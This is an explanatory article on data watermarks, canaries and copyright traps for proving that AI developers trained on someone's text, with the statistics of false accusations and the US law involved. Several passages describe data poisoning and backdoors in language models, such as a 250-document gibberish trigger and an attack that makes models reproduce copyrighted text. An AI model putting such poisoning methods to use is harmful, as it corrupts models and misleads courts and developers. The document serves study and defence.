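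The published text will almost certainly have the lower loss, because the model has learned about Harry Potter from encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages that exist because the book was published. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web where people had spent decades writing about Leo Osborne. The same objection applies to the argument of authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, since a model could learn enough for a summary from Wikipedia.

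### Ranking a canary among its alternatives

The remedy is to draw a secret at random and make sure that it influences nothing else on the web. Let X be the set of secrets the publisher could have chosen. She draws one of them, x, with equal probability for each, and plants it. After the developer releases a model, she calculates the model's loss on every member of X and sorts them from lowest to highest. She accuses the developer only if x is among the first k. Zhang and colleagues show that

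false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible secrets.

The proof does not require knowing how the developer trained the model. Any model trained without the canary ranks the members of X in some order, and at most k of them can be in the first k places. The publisher's draw had no influence on the model, so x is equally likely to be any member of X, and the chance that it is in one of those places is at most k/|X|. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all possible training outcomes.

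There are a billion nine-digit identifiers, from 000000000 to 999999999. If a model was trained without a news article's real identifier, the chance that this identifier has the lowest loss of all is one in a billion, and the chance that it ranks in the lowest 1,000 is one in a million. A publisher who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can count any rank down to ten million as a positive result. She can also compare the real identifier with a random sample instead of calculating a billion losses. The chance that it has a lower loss than 9,999 others drawn at random is one in 10,000 if the model was trained without it.

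The bound also covers a model that happens to assign an unusually high probability to one text, such as the number 456844200. This would lead to a false accusation only if the publisher had drawn that number.

The canary must not spread through readers' discussion, as Harry Potter did. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in the code of a web page, where readers won't see it and have no reason to discuss it. Someone may still copy the whole page. A model trained on the copy would test positive, which would correctly show that the developer used the text, but not that it took the text from the publisher's site.

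If owners planted nothing, the only test Zhang and colleagues accept is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. They treat this as a ranking test too. If the auditor tries |P| prompts and there are |U| plausible outputs, the false positive rate is roughly |P|/|U|, so short prompts and long passages give the strongest evidence. This estimate is looser than the one for canaries because it assumes that all plausible outputs are equally likely, and nobody can count them. The model could also have learned a much-quoted passage from someone else's page.

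### Eight phrases with random answers

Many companies let outsiders read a model's answers but not its probabilities, so an auditor can't calculate the loss. DyePack, the backdoor watermark for benchmarks, needs only the answers. Cheng and colleagues add a phrase to some questions and mark a planted answer as correct.

A single phrase isn't enough to prove that the data was used, because a model that is unsure may favour one option, and that option may happen to be the planted one. In tests with one phrase on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, two of the five models gave the planted answer more often than any other before they had trained on the marked questions.

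Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases (B in total), such as "Find the hidden gem!" and "Go with your gut feeling." For each phrase, they draw one of K options at random as the target. To test a model, they ask it all the questions that contain a given phrase and note which option it picks most often. If that option is the target, the phrase counts as a match.

A model trained without the benchmark has some favourite option for each phrase, and those favourites have nothing to do with the targets. Each target therefore matches with probability 1/K. The matches are also independent of one another, because the benchmark's makers drew each target separately. This holds even if the model answers A to everything. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, written Binomial(B, 1/K), so

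P(at least m matches) = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

where the sum runs from i = m to B, and C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B.

With eight phrases and ten options, the chance of exactly seven matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9, or 7.2 in ten million. The chance of eight is 0.1⁸, or 0.1 in ten million. The chance of seven or more is therefore 7.3 in ten million. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

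| Matches out of eight | Chance in a model trained without the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57% |
| 2 or more | 19% |
| 3 or more | 3.8% |
| 4 or more | 0.50% |
| 5 or more | 0.043% |
| 7 or more | 0.000073% |

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Gemma. Two of their three datasets were multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, which had ten options in these tests, and Big-Bench-Hard, which had seven. The third, Alpaca, is a collection of instructions with free-form answers, so the researchers sorted replies by their opening words, such as "Ah, an interesting one!"

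After training on the marked MMLU-Pro questions, four models matched all eight phrases and Llama-3.1 matched seven. On Big-Bench-Hard, all five models matched all eight. No model matched more than one before training. On Alpaca, Llama-2 matched only four. The formula gives a 0.50% chance of that, but the paper prints 5.02%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

Cheng and colleagues simulated contamination in these tests by fine-tuning finished models for one pass on the marked questions, whereas a real developer might scrape a benchmark along with billions of other pages. In a harder test they mixed 1,500 marked questions with 5,200 from another benchmark, and the models matched between five and eight phrases. The mixture contained only 1.6 million tokens, and they lacked the resources to test a corpus of 10 or 20 billion. DyePack may therefore miss a model that was trained on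 the questions during pretraining, but its protection against false accusations still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

### Word pairs in ordinary sentences

DyePack requires questions with wrong answers. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, published in May 2026, proposes a mark that is meant to preserve every question's meaning and can also be detected from a model's replies alone. The secret is a list of 250 word pairs, drawn at random from fairly common words in the dataset. GPT-5 edits the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. In one example, it added "people" and "planet" to a question about protecting animals' natural habitats.

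To test a model, the auditor sends it "Please generate a QA question" 20,000 times. For each possible word pair, she calculates the correlation between the two words' appearances in the replies, then subtracts the same correlation in the original dataset. If the difference is at least 0.03, the pair counts as raised. She then checks whether the secret list contains more raised pairs than a random list would.

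This is like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose there are N possible pairs, of which R are raised, and the secret list contains d of them. If the replies have nothing to do with the list, the chance that it contains at least m raised pairs is

p = Σ C(R, i) · C(N − R, d − i) / C(N, d)

summed over all i from m upwards. For example, if a tenth of 100,000 possible pairs are raised, a random list of 250 should contain about 25 of them. The chance of 45 or more is a little under one in 10,000.

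The researchers fine-tuned four models on marked versions of three benchmarks, using five secret lists for each combination of model and benchmark. They detected the mark in 58 of the 60 runs at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. They also tested 1,000 random lists on each of two unmarked models, and the actual false positive rate generally stayed at or below 5%.

They found that a rival method called STAMP can produce too many false positives. Its user rewords a dataset several times, releases one version and tests whether a model predicts that version better than the private ones. On models trained on none of the versions, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% was wrong up to 15.8% of the time. One version can happen to be easier to predict than the others, and averaging over a thousand questions can make this chance difference look like strong evidence. More questions don't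 help because the rank bound depends on the number of possible secrets. An owner who makes nine complete versions and releases one at random has only nine possible secrets, so the bound can't guarantee a false positive rate below one in nine.

Like any mark, the word-pair method can't protect data that the owner has already released. The researchers tested it only on fine-tuning, and they don't claim that it would survive a developer deliberately rewriting the whole dataset. The edits may also change a question's correct answer. Another language model classified the answer as unchanged in about 96% of the questions, so a benchmark maker would want to check for damaged ones before release.

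### Conditions for trusting the numbers

All three guarantees depend on the secret being random and fixed before the test. A benchmark maker who chose DyePack's targets after looking at a model's answers could get eight matches from any model. She can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the targets before releasing the data, provided she doesn't publish hundreds of commitments and later reveal only the one that worked.

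The secret also has to stay out of other text. If a forum post explains that the answer to every "hidden gem" question is C, a model can learn this without training on the benchmark. A malicious person who found a publisher's canary could copy it onto hundreds of other sites, so that models never trained on her articles would test positive. Once she reveals the canary to prove her case, she can't rely on it for models trained later.

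Testing many models raises the risk of a false accusation. At a false positive rate of 1%, an auditor who tests 100 models trained without her data will get one false alarm on average. Models built from the same base may also produce false alarms together, since they tend to give similar outputs and she is testing them for the same secret. If she tries several wordings of the test on each model and reports only the best result, she has to count every attempt as a test. DyePack's false positive rate is low enough that, with a threshold of seven matches out of eight, the chance of even one false accusation among 1,000 models is at most 0.073%.

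A low false positive rate is also easy to mistake for the chance that an accused developer is innocent. It is the chance that the test flags a developer who is innocent. Suppose ten of 1,000 models were trained on a publisher's articles, and her test has a false positive rate of 1% and misses nothing. It will flag those ten and about ten others, so about half the developers she accuses will be innocent. If a canary ranks first among a billion candidates, a false positive is so unlikely that this problem practically disappears.

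### When the developer answers back

An accused developer can produce evidence of its own. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel*, imagine a lawsuit over a public image dataset with a backdoor watermark. The owner uses a statistical test to show the court that her watermark, a stamp on the images, makes the developer's model choose her label. The developer searches the dataset for the stamp, then trains a program to produce a different-looking pattern that has the same effect on the model's answers. This pattern passes the test as well as the owner's stamp does. Li and colleagues conclude that such a test isn't enough to establish infringement.

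The forgery exposes a weakness in the usual test for these marks, which compares the model's answers to many pictures with and without the stamp. A tiny p-value means that the model responds to the stamp reliably, but it doesn't measure how many models trained without the data would also respond. Testing more pictures doesn't fix this, and a test that uses a single DyePack phrase has the same weakness.

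However, the developer's forged pattern doesn't explain why the model responds to the owner's stamp. If the owner chose several stamps and labels at random and fixed them before release, a model that wasn't trained on her data would be very unlikely to match them. The developer's pattern is expected to work, because the developer fitted it to the model. If the owner has no dated record, a court couldn't tell which of the two working patterns came first. A dishonest owner could also fit a pattern to a model that never used her data and then claim to have planted it.

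A developer could instead claim that it might have built the same model without the disputed item. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, call the evidence for this claim a proof of repudiation. The proof is a training log that lists the batch of examples used at each step and the model's parameters before and after. A court's expert can repeat each step and check that the resulting parameters are almost the same as those in the log.

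To forge the log, the developer takes each batch that contained the item, tries other batches from the same data without the item, and picks the one that would have changed the parameters most similarly. The resulting log seems to describe how the model could have been trained on data that never included the item. Kong and colleagues produced acceptable logs for at least 98.8% of the pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

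Forging a log failed for outliers, items unlike the rest of the data, because no other batch had the same effect. A random canary is an outlier by design, so this defence should be much weaker against it, although Kong and colleagues tested image models, not language models. A forged log is also a logically flawed answer to a rank test, because the developer chose the substitute batches to imitate the canary's effect, and that choice depended on the secret. The log shows that the developer could have produced the model another way, but gives no reason to think that the developer did.

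### A canary string that many pages quote

The canary string from BIG-bench doesn't meet these conditions. It is long and random, so a model that recites it must have trained on text that contained it. But the string is public and has spread across the web, so the model may have seen it without training on the benchmark itself.

*reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the older models that could recite the string. The evidence about GPT-4 is stronger. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a finding that the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. A blog post about the string wouldn't contain that code, so the model had probably trained on the benchmark's files or copies of them.

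Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves instead of the canary string, and this has led to an argument about how developers should keep benchmarks out of training data. The LessWrong post's author considers Google's method weaker because Google has to know about a benchmark before it can search for its questions, and because people also discuss questions in their own words. The author's example is ornithologists debating the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. *reasons to care about canary strings* argues that filtering on the string would remove much of this material with little effort.

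A commenter who is evidently Dave Orr, the Google employee, replied that Google's method is the stronger of the two because it should catch the hummingbird question with or without a string. When someone doubted that the method would catch every online discussion of a distinctive question, he conceded that it wasn't perfect. He also said that he would use both methods if it were up to him. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* recommends both too. That seems right, since a string protects a benchmark that no developer has heard of, and a search for questions finds copies from which someone has removed the string.

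Claude Opus 4.5's ability to recite the string is harder to explain than Gemini's, because Anthropic says it did filter on the string. The company describes two other filters in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The other broke text into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens and removed any document that shared more than 40% of them with a benchmark. Anthropic says unusual formatting can get a document past these filters. This could be how the string got through, but the company doesn't discuss that.

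Anthropic did find contamination from another benchmark, the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model mistakenly arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671. It then wrote the correct answer, 237, which it couldn't have got from its own working. Anthropic searched its training data and found that reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by models had survived the filters. An outsider could have noticed the suspicious answer but couldn't have searched the training data. Anthropic recommends attaching canary strings to new benchmarks and to the answers that models give when tested on them.

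Benchmark makers can avoid the problem by never showing developers the questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners, who tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Encryption hides the questions from Google, so it can't use them to improve later models. This works only if the developer takes part, and it can't help a publisher whose articles have to be public.

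## How often planted marks fail

Choosing a canary at random protects innocent developers even if the canary barely affects the model. But a developer can train on every page of an owner's site and still pass the test if the mark left too faint a trace or the developer removed it before training. No formula gives the chance of such a miss, so researchers have to estimate it by planting marks, training models and counting how many marks they can detect.

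### Traps in 7,500 books

Meeus and colleagues ran the first experiment with copyright traps in 2024. They worked with the team behind CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They expected such a small model to memorise little of so much text, which would make it a hard case. On books without traps, two leading membership inference tests did barely better than guessing.

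The researchers then hid one trap in each of 7,500 other books. Another model, LLaMA-2 7B, wrote 6,000 of them, and the remaining 1,500 were excerpts from the books. CroissantLLM trained on each book twice.

Each trap's score was CroissantLLM's loss on it divided by LLaMA-2's loss, which partly corrects for some traps being easier to predict than others. These scores were compared with those of similar traps that had never been planted. The table gives the AUC for the made-up traps, which is the chance that a randomly picked planted trap has a lower ratio than a randomly picked unplanted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

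| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A 50-token trap, about a sentence or two, left no clear trace in the model after 100 repetitions. Meeus and colleagues wondered whether the model had learned little from the traps because they were unrelated to the books around them. But 50-token excerpts from the books, also repeated 100 times, did no better, with an AUC of 0.49. Among 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the more surprising ones were easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the least surprising to 0.8 for the most surprising.

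### What an AUC of 0.75 means for one accusation

An AUC describes how well a test sorts pairs of traps, but an author with one book has to decide whether to accuse one developer. She needs a threshold that an unplanted trap would rarely pass. Suppose she accepts a false positive rate of 1%, and the scores of planted and unplanted traps follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of planted traps that she detects is then

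Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.33 is the threshold in standard deviations. For the best traps in the table, this comes to about 8%. The real scores may not follow bell curves, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how far an AUC of 0.75 is from catching three developers in four.

With a detection rate this low, a negative result is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use the book. If the author thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had used it, a negative test should lower her estimate only to 48%. A positive test should raise it to about 89%, so the trap might occasionally help her make a case.

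### Traps that survive deduplication

Repeating a trap makes it easier to detect but also easier to remove. Many developers delete duplicate documents, which does not affect a trap repeated inside a long book. A stricter method deletes the extra copies of any repeated run of 50 or more tokens, which could reduce 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to one. Meeus and colleagues thought the cost of this method would deter most developers, but it has already been used on some large public text collections, including RefinedWeb.

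In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) designed "fuzzy" traps to evade deduplication. In each copy, they replaced some of the original's tokens, using another language model to find replacements that fit the sentence. They put ten copies of a 100-token trap in each of 100 books and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on them. Exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered it to 0.87, and changing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59.

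The position of the changes also affects whether a filter detects the copies. With four changes in random places, the longest run shared by any two copies averaged 61 tokens, so a filter for 50-token runs would usually find a match. Spacing the changes evenly cut the average to 41 tokens and barely affected the AUC.

By the same bell-curve estimate, going from 0.90 to 0.87 lowers the detection rate from about 30% to 23%. Losing all but one copy would lower it much further, to about 2%. Shilov and colleagues tested the model straight after fine-tuning it on only 8.7 million tokens, so their results don't show that ten copies would be enough in pretraining.

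A developer could also try to delete near-copies, but doing so would remove a lot of ordinary text. In The Pile, a public collection widely used for training, almost 30% of the repeated passages that the researchers sampled had a near-copy with no more than four differences. The researchers concede that a determined developer could design a filter specifically for traps.

### Marks that look like ordinary pages

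The traps that are easiest to detect in a model are also the oddest to read, so filters for strange text can remove them. Meeus and colleagues say that common rule-based and perplexity filters did not remove their traps, but a quality classifier caught all the planted samples in *Winter Soldier*.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* takes the opposite approach and makes the mark as ordinary as possible. In the main example, a language model writes many different pages about the Heritage Pie, a non-existent Argentine dessert containing pheasant, okra and papaya. The owner picks these details at random from lists of plausible alternatives. To test a model, she compares its loss on the real details with its loss on 1,000 other combinations:

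z = (loss on the planted details − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of the losses on the alternatives

A z-score below −1.7 is significant at roughly the 5% level.

The researchers planted three kinds of mark in a sample of 10 million tokens and applied three filters. They designed the last filter themselves, for a developer who wants to remove marks. It looks for short phrases that stand out for how often they occur and how well a language model predicts them.

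| Mark | Filter for exact repeated runs | Filter for near-duplicate documents | Filter designed to find marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 10 characters, 10 copies | Missed it | Missed it | Found it |
| Identical 100-token passage, 25 copies | Removed about half | Missed it | Found it |
| 25 different pages about the pie | Missed them | Missed them | Missed them |

None of these filters checks facts, but a developer might still discard the claim about the pie if it distrusted claims found on only one website, as US security agencies suggest doing for captioned images.

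Varied pages also leave a weaker trace than identical ones, though the difference shrinks as the number of pages grows. In a model with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, 256 pages were enough for a significant result at every page length tested. The trace weakened as the training data grew to a billion tokens, still far less than commercial models use.

### Traces that fade with more training

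A mark that gets past the filters can still fade during the rest of pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. In one, they added benchmark questions early in the run and measured how much these raised the model's scores later. Much of the effect had disappeared by the end of the run, and it remained clearest for questions repeated 144 times.

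The pie mark was still detectable after a mild form of post-training. The researchers trained OLMo-7B, a finished open model, on another 100 million tokens that included 1,000 pages about the pie. The z-score was −5.4 before they fine-tuned the model on trivia questions and −4.6 afterward. The fine-tuned model also answered 76.5% of questions about the pie correctly. A data owner could ask a commercial model such questions even if its probabilities aren't available. But the mark may be harder to detect after commercial post-training, which is longer and more varied. Fine-tuning on trivia also encourages a model to recall facts, and the pages about the pie were among the last things this model had trained on.

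Reinforcement learning may be more damaging. In this training, which developers use to make reasoning models, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, first fine-tuned models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Some of the ten contamination tests they tried could distinguish these questions from others in the same benchmarks. After brief reinforcement learning on different problems, the accuracy of most of those tests fell much closer to chance, but the models kept their inflated scores. Further ordinary fine-tuning didn't hide the contamination.

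The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. When they removed it, most of the evidence survived. They suggest that clipping lets the model's confidence on new questions catch up with its confidence on the questions it trained on, and the tests depend on the gap between the two. In a second experiment, they trained finished reasoning models on benchmark questions as the last step. Nearly all the tests failed immediately, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not been trained on.

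Wang and colleagues tested ordinary benchmark questions, not planted marks. A random canary might last longer, since practice at solving problems shouldn't help a model predict other random numbers. A backdoor watermark might also last, because Hu and colleagues' malicious backdoor survived every stage of post-training.

Companies sometimes also compress a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely, which seems to weaken the marks only slightly. Compressing CroissantLLM to four bits per parameter lowered the AUC of the best traps only from 0.75 to 0.70.

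### Stronger canaries

Some of the best results come from privacy audits, in which developers plant canaries in their own data to estimate how much private information a model might leak. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that developers have underestimated leaks because they planted random canaries, which models memorise poorly. They added short secrets to the ends of ordinary texts and trained ten models on them. These are the shares of canaries they detected in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, at a false positive rate of 1%:

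| Secret | Trained on the secret only, as in fine-tuning | Trained on the whole text, as in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Tokens unlikely to follow one another | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| New token added to the model's vocabulary | 49.6% | 13.2% |

Only the developer can add a token to the vocabulary, so a publisher couldn't achieve the 49.6%. The best canary an outsider could plant reached 19.2%, or 10.0% with the pretraining method. Both columns come from fine-tuning finished models, so the pretraining column doesn't measure real pretraining.

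The results also depend on choices that outsiders can't influence. In Llama-3.2-1B, detection was 28% for new tokens and 44% for random ones. When Panda and colleagues increased that model's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, detection of the new tokens rose to 55%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk compared similar canaries in real pretraining, appending them to made-up conversations. Rare tokens worked best and left some trace even when a conversation appeared only once. Random tokens, and tokens to which the model assigned low probability, leaked significantly only when a conversation appeared 16 times. The result for rare tokens is encouraging for publishers, since anyone can put one on a web page, but each rare token ended 4,000 different conversations, which is more like marking a large forum than marking one article. Noise added to the numbers that represent words inside the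 model did even better on text that appeared once, but someone who only publishes text can't add it.

### Newer marks for datasets and images

People who sell data through a broker may be able to mark only a small share of it without arousing suspicion. *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, presented by Wang, Zhu and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes a watermark for this situation that alters 1% of the examples. A model trained on the data responds to the trigger with, for example, one planted label 20% of the time and another 80%, and the owner can test for the labels or the proportions.

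On average, 89.4% of the triggered inputs produced a planted response, but this figure doesn't measure how many guilty developers the test caught. When the owner could see only the model's labels, the test missed one type of trigger, a subtle warping of the picture, on two of the three image collections (p = 0.27 and 0.31). When the owner could also see the model's confidence, the test detected every type. In nine tests on GPT-2, a small language model, the planted words alone never gave a significant result, but their proportions always did. The test flags a developer if either result is significant at 5%, which could raise the false positive rate to as much as 10%.

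For image generators, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, published a mark in October 2026. The owner blends a little of one secret picture into every image in her collection, using mainly its broad patterns of light and colour. For each frequency in an image, from broad patterns to fine detail, the marked value is

(1 − αM) · X + αM · V

where X comes from the original image and V from the secret picture. The blending strength α is only 0.02, and M falls from 1 for the broadest patterns towards 0 for fine detail. A generator fine-tuned on the collection tends to reproduce the faint pattern, and the owner trains a small program to recognise it.

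The researchers tested the mark on a collection of Pokémon pictures with two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. In some tests they altered the marked pictures, regenerated them with another model or rewrote their captions before training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the program recognised 91.1% of the generated images on average and 65.9% in the worst test. The next-best method averaged 73.2%.

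Ho and colleagues tested a program that judged, from 30 images per model, whether an image generator had been trained on marked pictures. It was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 58.5% of the time in the worst test, where guessing would have given 50%. That test used the newer generator, trained with routine random changes to the pictures. The researchers fixed the decision threshold in advance, as a real auditor would have to, and it may have been wrong for this case. They also marked every picture in the collection by default and only fine-tuned existing generators. A few marked pictures in a huge pretraining set would be much harder to detect.

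### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

Souly and colleagues installed their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, whereas a trap repeated 1,000 times is still easy to miss. The difference in the amount of planted text is smaller than these counts suggest, because each backdoor document was much longer than a trap.

| | Copyright trap | Gibberish backdoor | Heritage Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
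| Planted text | 1,000 copies of one passage | 250 documents sharing a phrase | 256 different pages on one subject |
| Amount | 100,000 tokens, used twice | About 420,000 tokens | About 51,000 words, at 200 per page |
| Model size | 1.3 billion parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 160 million |
| Total training data | 3 trillion tokens | About 12 to 260 billion tokens | 100 million tokens |
| Sign of success | Lower loss on one passage | Gibberish after the phrase | Lower loss on one set of details |
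| Result | AUC of 0.75 | Worked at every size | Significant at 5% |

The backdoor used about four times as much planted text as the trap, or twice as much if you count both passes over the trap. Model size can't explain the difference in results, because CroissantLLM's size is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

Dilution might explain some of it. CroissantLLM trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in most of the backdoor experiments. Doubling the clean data made little difference to the backdoor, but the difference here is about a hundredfold. *Hubble* and the pie experiments both found that dilution reduces memorisation of text.

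The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model has to memorize 100 particular tokens to recite a trap, but it only has to learn one simple rule for the backdoor, and all 250 documents are examples of that rule. This difference seems the most natural explanation, but none of these experiments isolated its effect.

The measurements also differ, since Souly and colleagues looked for a dramatic change in the model's output, while Meeus and colleagues looked for a slight drop in loss on one passage. Meeus and colleagues tried to make their test more sensitive by showing the model the 100 tokens that came before the trap in the book. For 50-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.69, but for 100-token traps, which worked best, it hardly changed. Better measurement can therefore recover some missed traps.

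Bordt and Pawelczyk planted canaries and backdoors in the same model, so the two can be compared without differences in model or corpus affecting the result. Both backdoors worked, one making the model repeat the user's prompt and the other making it write gibberish. But the backdoors took up 0.1% and 0.01% of the training data, or about 210 million and 21 million tokens, while no canary text appeared more than 16 times. A fair comparison would plant equal amounts of each and set the same false positive rate for both tests.

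If simple rules are easier to plant than exact strings, owners have to choose between a backdoor watermark, which would be more reliable, and a trap, which is easier to defend as harmless.

### Who can afford a reliable mark

Meeus and colleagues accept that including 1,000 copies of a trap may be impractical for a book author, but an online publisher can spread them across many pages. A news site, for example, could put one in each of 1,000 articles, adding only 100 tokens to each page. They also put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, a crawler used by the public web archive Common Crawl, collected it.

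A large publisher can also combine several traps. If each trap has an AUC of 0.75 and the traps' scores vary independently, the bell-curve estimate gives a detection rate of about 93% for 16 traps, still with a 1% false positive rate. At one copy per article, the 16 traps would take 16,000 articles, and the developer would have to train on nearly all of them.

A novelist with only one book cannot do anything similar. Her publisher could hide the same trap in many authors' books, but a positive test would show only that the developer had used some of those books, not necessarily hers.

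An illustrator who worries about someone fine-tuning an image generator on her work has a better option. SpectralCanary takes about 0.4 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor and doesn't require her to publish extra copies. She would still need images from comparable generators that hadn't trained on her pictures to establish a baseline score.

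## What the law says about planting and removing marks

A mark that survives training can show that a developer copied a text, but to win in court, the owner also has to show that the copying broke a law. Publishers of phone books and song lyrics faced this problem well before anyone planted text for language models.

### Copying that broke no law

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a phone company in Kansas, hid a few invented entries among the roughly 7,700 listings in its directory. Feist wanted to publish a larger directory covering the areas of 11 phone companies, and Rural was the only one that refused to license its listings. Feist used them anyway. Its staff checked nearly 5,000 of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 entries in Feist's directory were still identical to Rural's,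 including four that Rural had invented.

The invented entries left little doubt that Feist had copied, and Rural won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed, and its decision is still the law. Copyright covers only what an author created with at least a little creativity. A subscriber's name, town and phone number are facts, so copyright doesn't cover them, no matter how much effort it took to collect them. A compiler can own an original selection or arrangement of facts, but anyone may copy the facts themselves.

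By the same reasoning, copyright probably doesn't protect a randomly drawn canary, since choosing it took no creativity. A publisher would have to sue over the article around it.

Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, lost its case despite having a better mark. No court tested its evidence, so this account follows its complaint. Genius noticed that the lyrics Google displayed above its search results sometimes matched Genius's character for character. In August 2016 it began mixing straight and curly apostrophes in some songs, in a pattern that spelled "REDHANDED" when read as the dots and dashes of Morse code. Genius told Google in May 2017 that it had found the pattern in Google's lyrics, and Google eventually named LyricFind, a Canadian company, as the supplier of those lyrics.

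The pattern disappeared from Google's results around the time the Wall Street Journal reported on it in June 2019. Genius then made a second pattern spelling "GENIUS" and kept it secret. It put the old pattern in one group of songs, the new one in another and both in a third. Only the new pattern appeared on Google, even in songs that carried both. Genius suspected that someone was removing the pattern the newspaper had made public.

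Genius only had a licence to display the lyrics, whose copyright usually belongs to music publishers, so it sued for unfair competition and breach of its terms of service, which banned commercial copying, rather than for copyright infringement. But the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. A district court dismissed the suit on this ground in 2020, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). Genius argued that a contract is different because it binds only the people who agreed to it. The court replied that Genius was using its contract to control copying, which copyright law already governs. It left open whether other contract claims might avoid preemption, and its order isn't binding precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

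According to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022), the ruling means that others can generally copy a transcription without its curator's permission, unless the curator owns the copyright. Platforms such as Reddit are in a similar position because their users own their posts.

Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying* disputes that the apostrophes proved that Google copied the lyrics. This objection has some force, because a mark can show where a text came from without showing who copied it, and Google had received the lyrics from LyricFind. A developer that buys a dataset from a broker could also say that it got the text from someone else, although the developer would still have made its own copy when it trained on the data.

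A novelist who owns the copyright to her book can sue for infringement, so she avoids Genius's problem. But the developer can admit that it copied the book, which is all a trap would prove, and argue that the copying was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. By June 2026, some courts had accepted this argument for many kinds of AI training and others were still considering it, according to an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reprinted on Techdirt's *ai training* page.

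Planted data can also create the appearance of copyright infringement. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that makes a model produce copyrighted text. The researchers warn that copyright trolls, who sue mainly for money, might use such an attack against AI companies. They found that the attack could be inconspicuous and survive developers' attempts to filter out copyrighted material. If a model reproduces a copyrighted passage, a court may therefore need to know who put the passage into the training data and why.

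### When planting could be a computer crime

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*18 U.S.C. § 1030*). Under the Act, a person commits a crime by knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Nearly every computer connected to the internet is protected. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission and intentionally caused the impairment.

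The Act also prohibits unauthorised access, and for years many courts applied this ban to people who had only broken a website's terms of service. The Supreme Court narrowed the ban in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that, since that ruling, misusing a site one may lawfully access doesn't violate the Act. An auditor who breaks a company's terms by testing its public chatbot is therefore fairly safe from this law, though the company could close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

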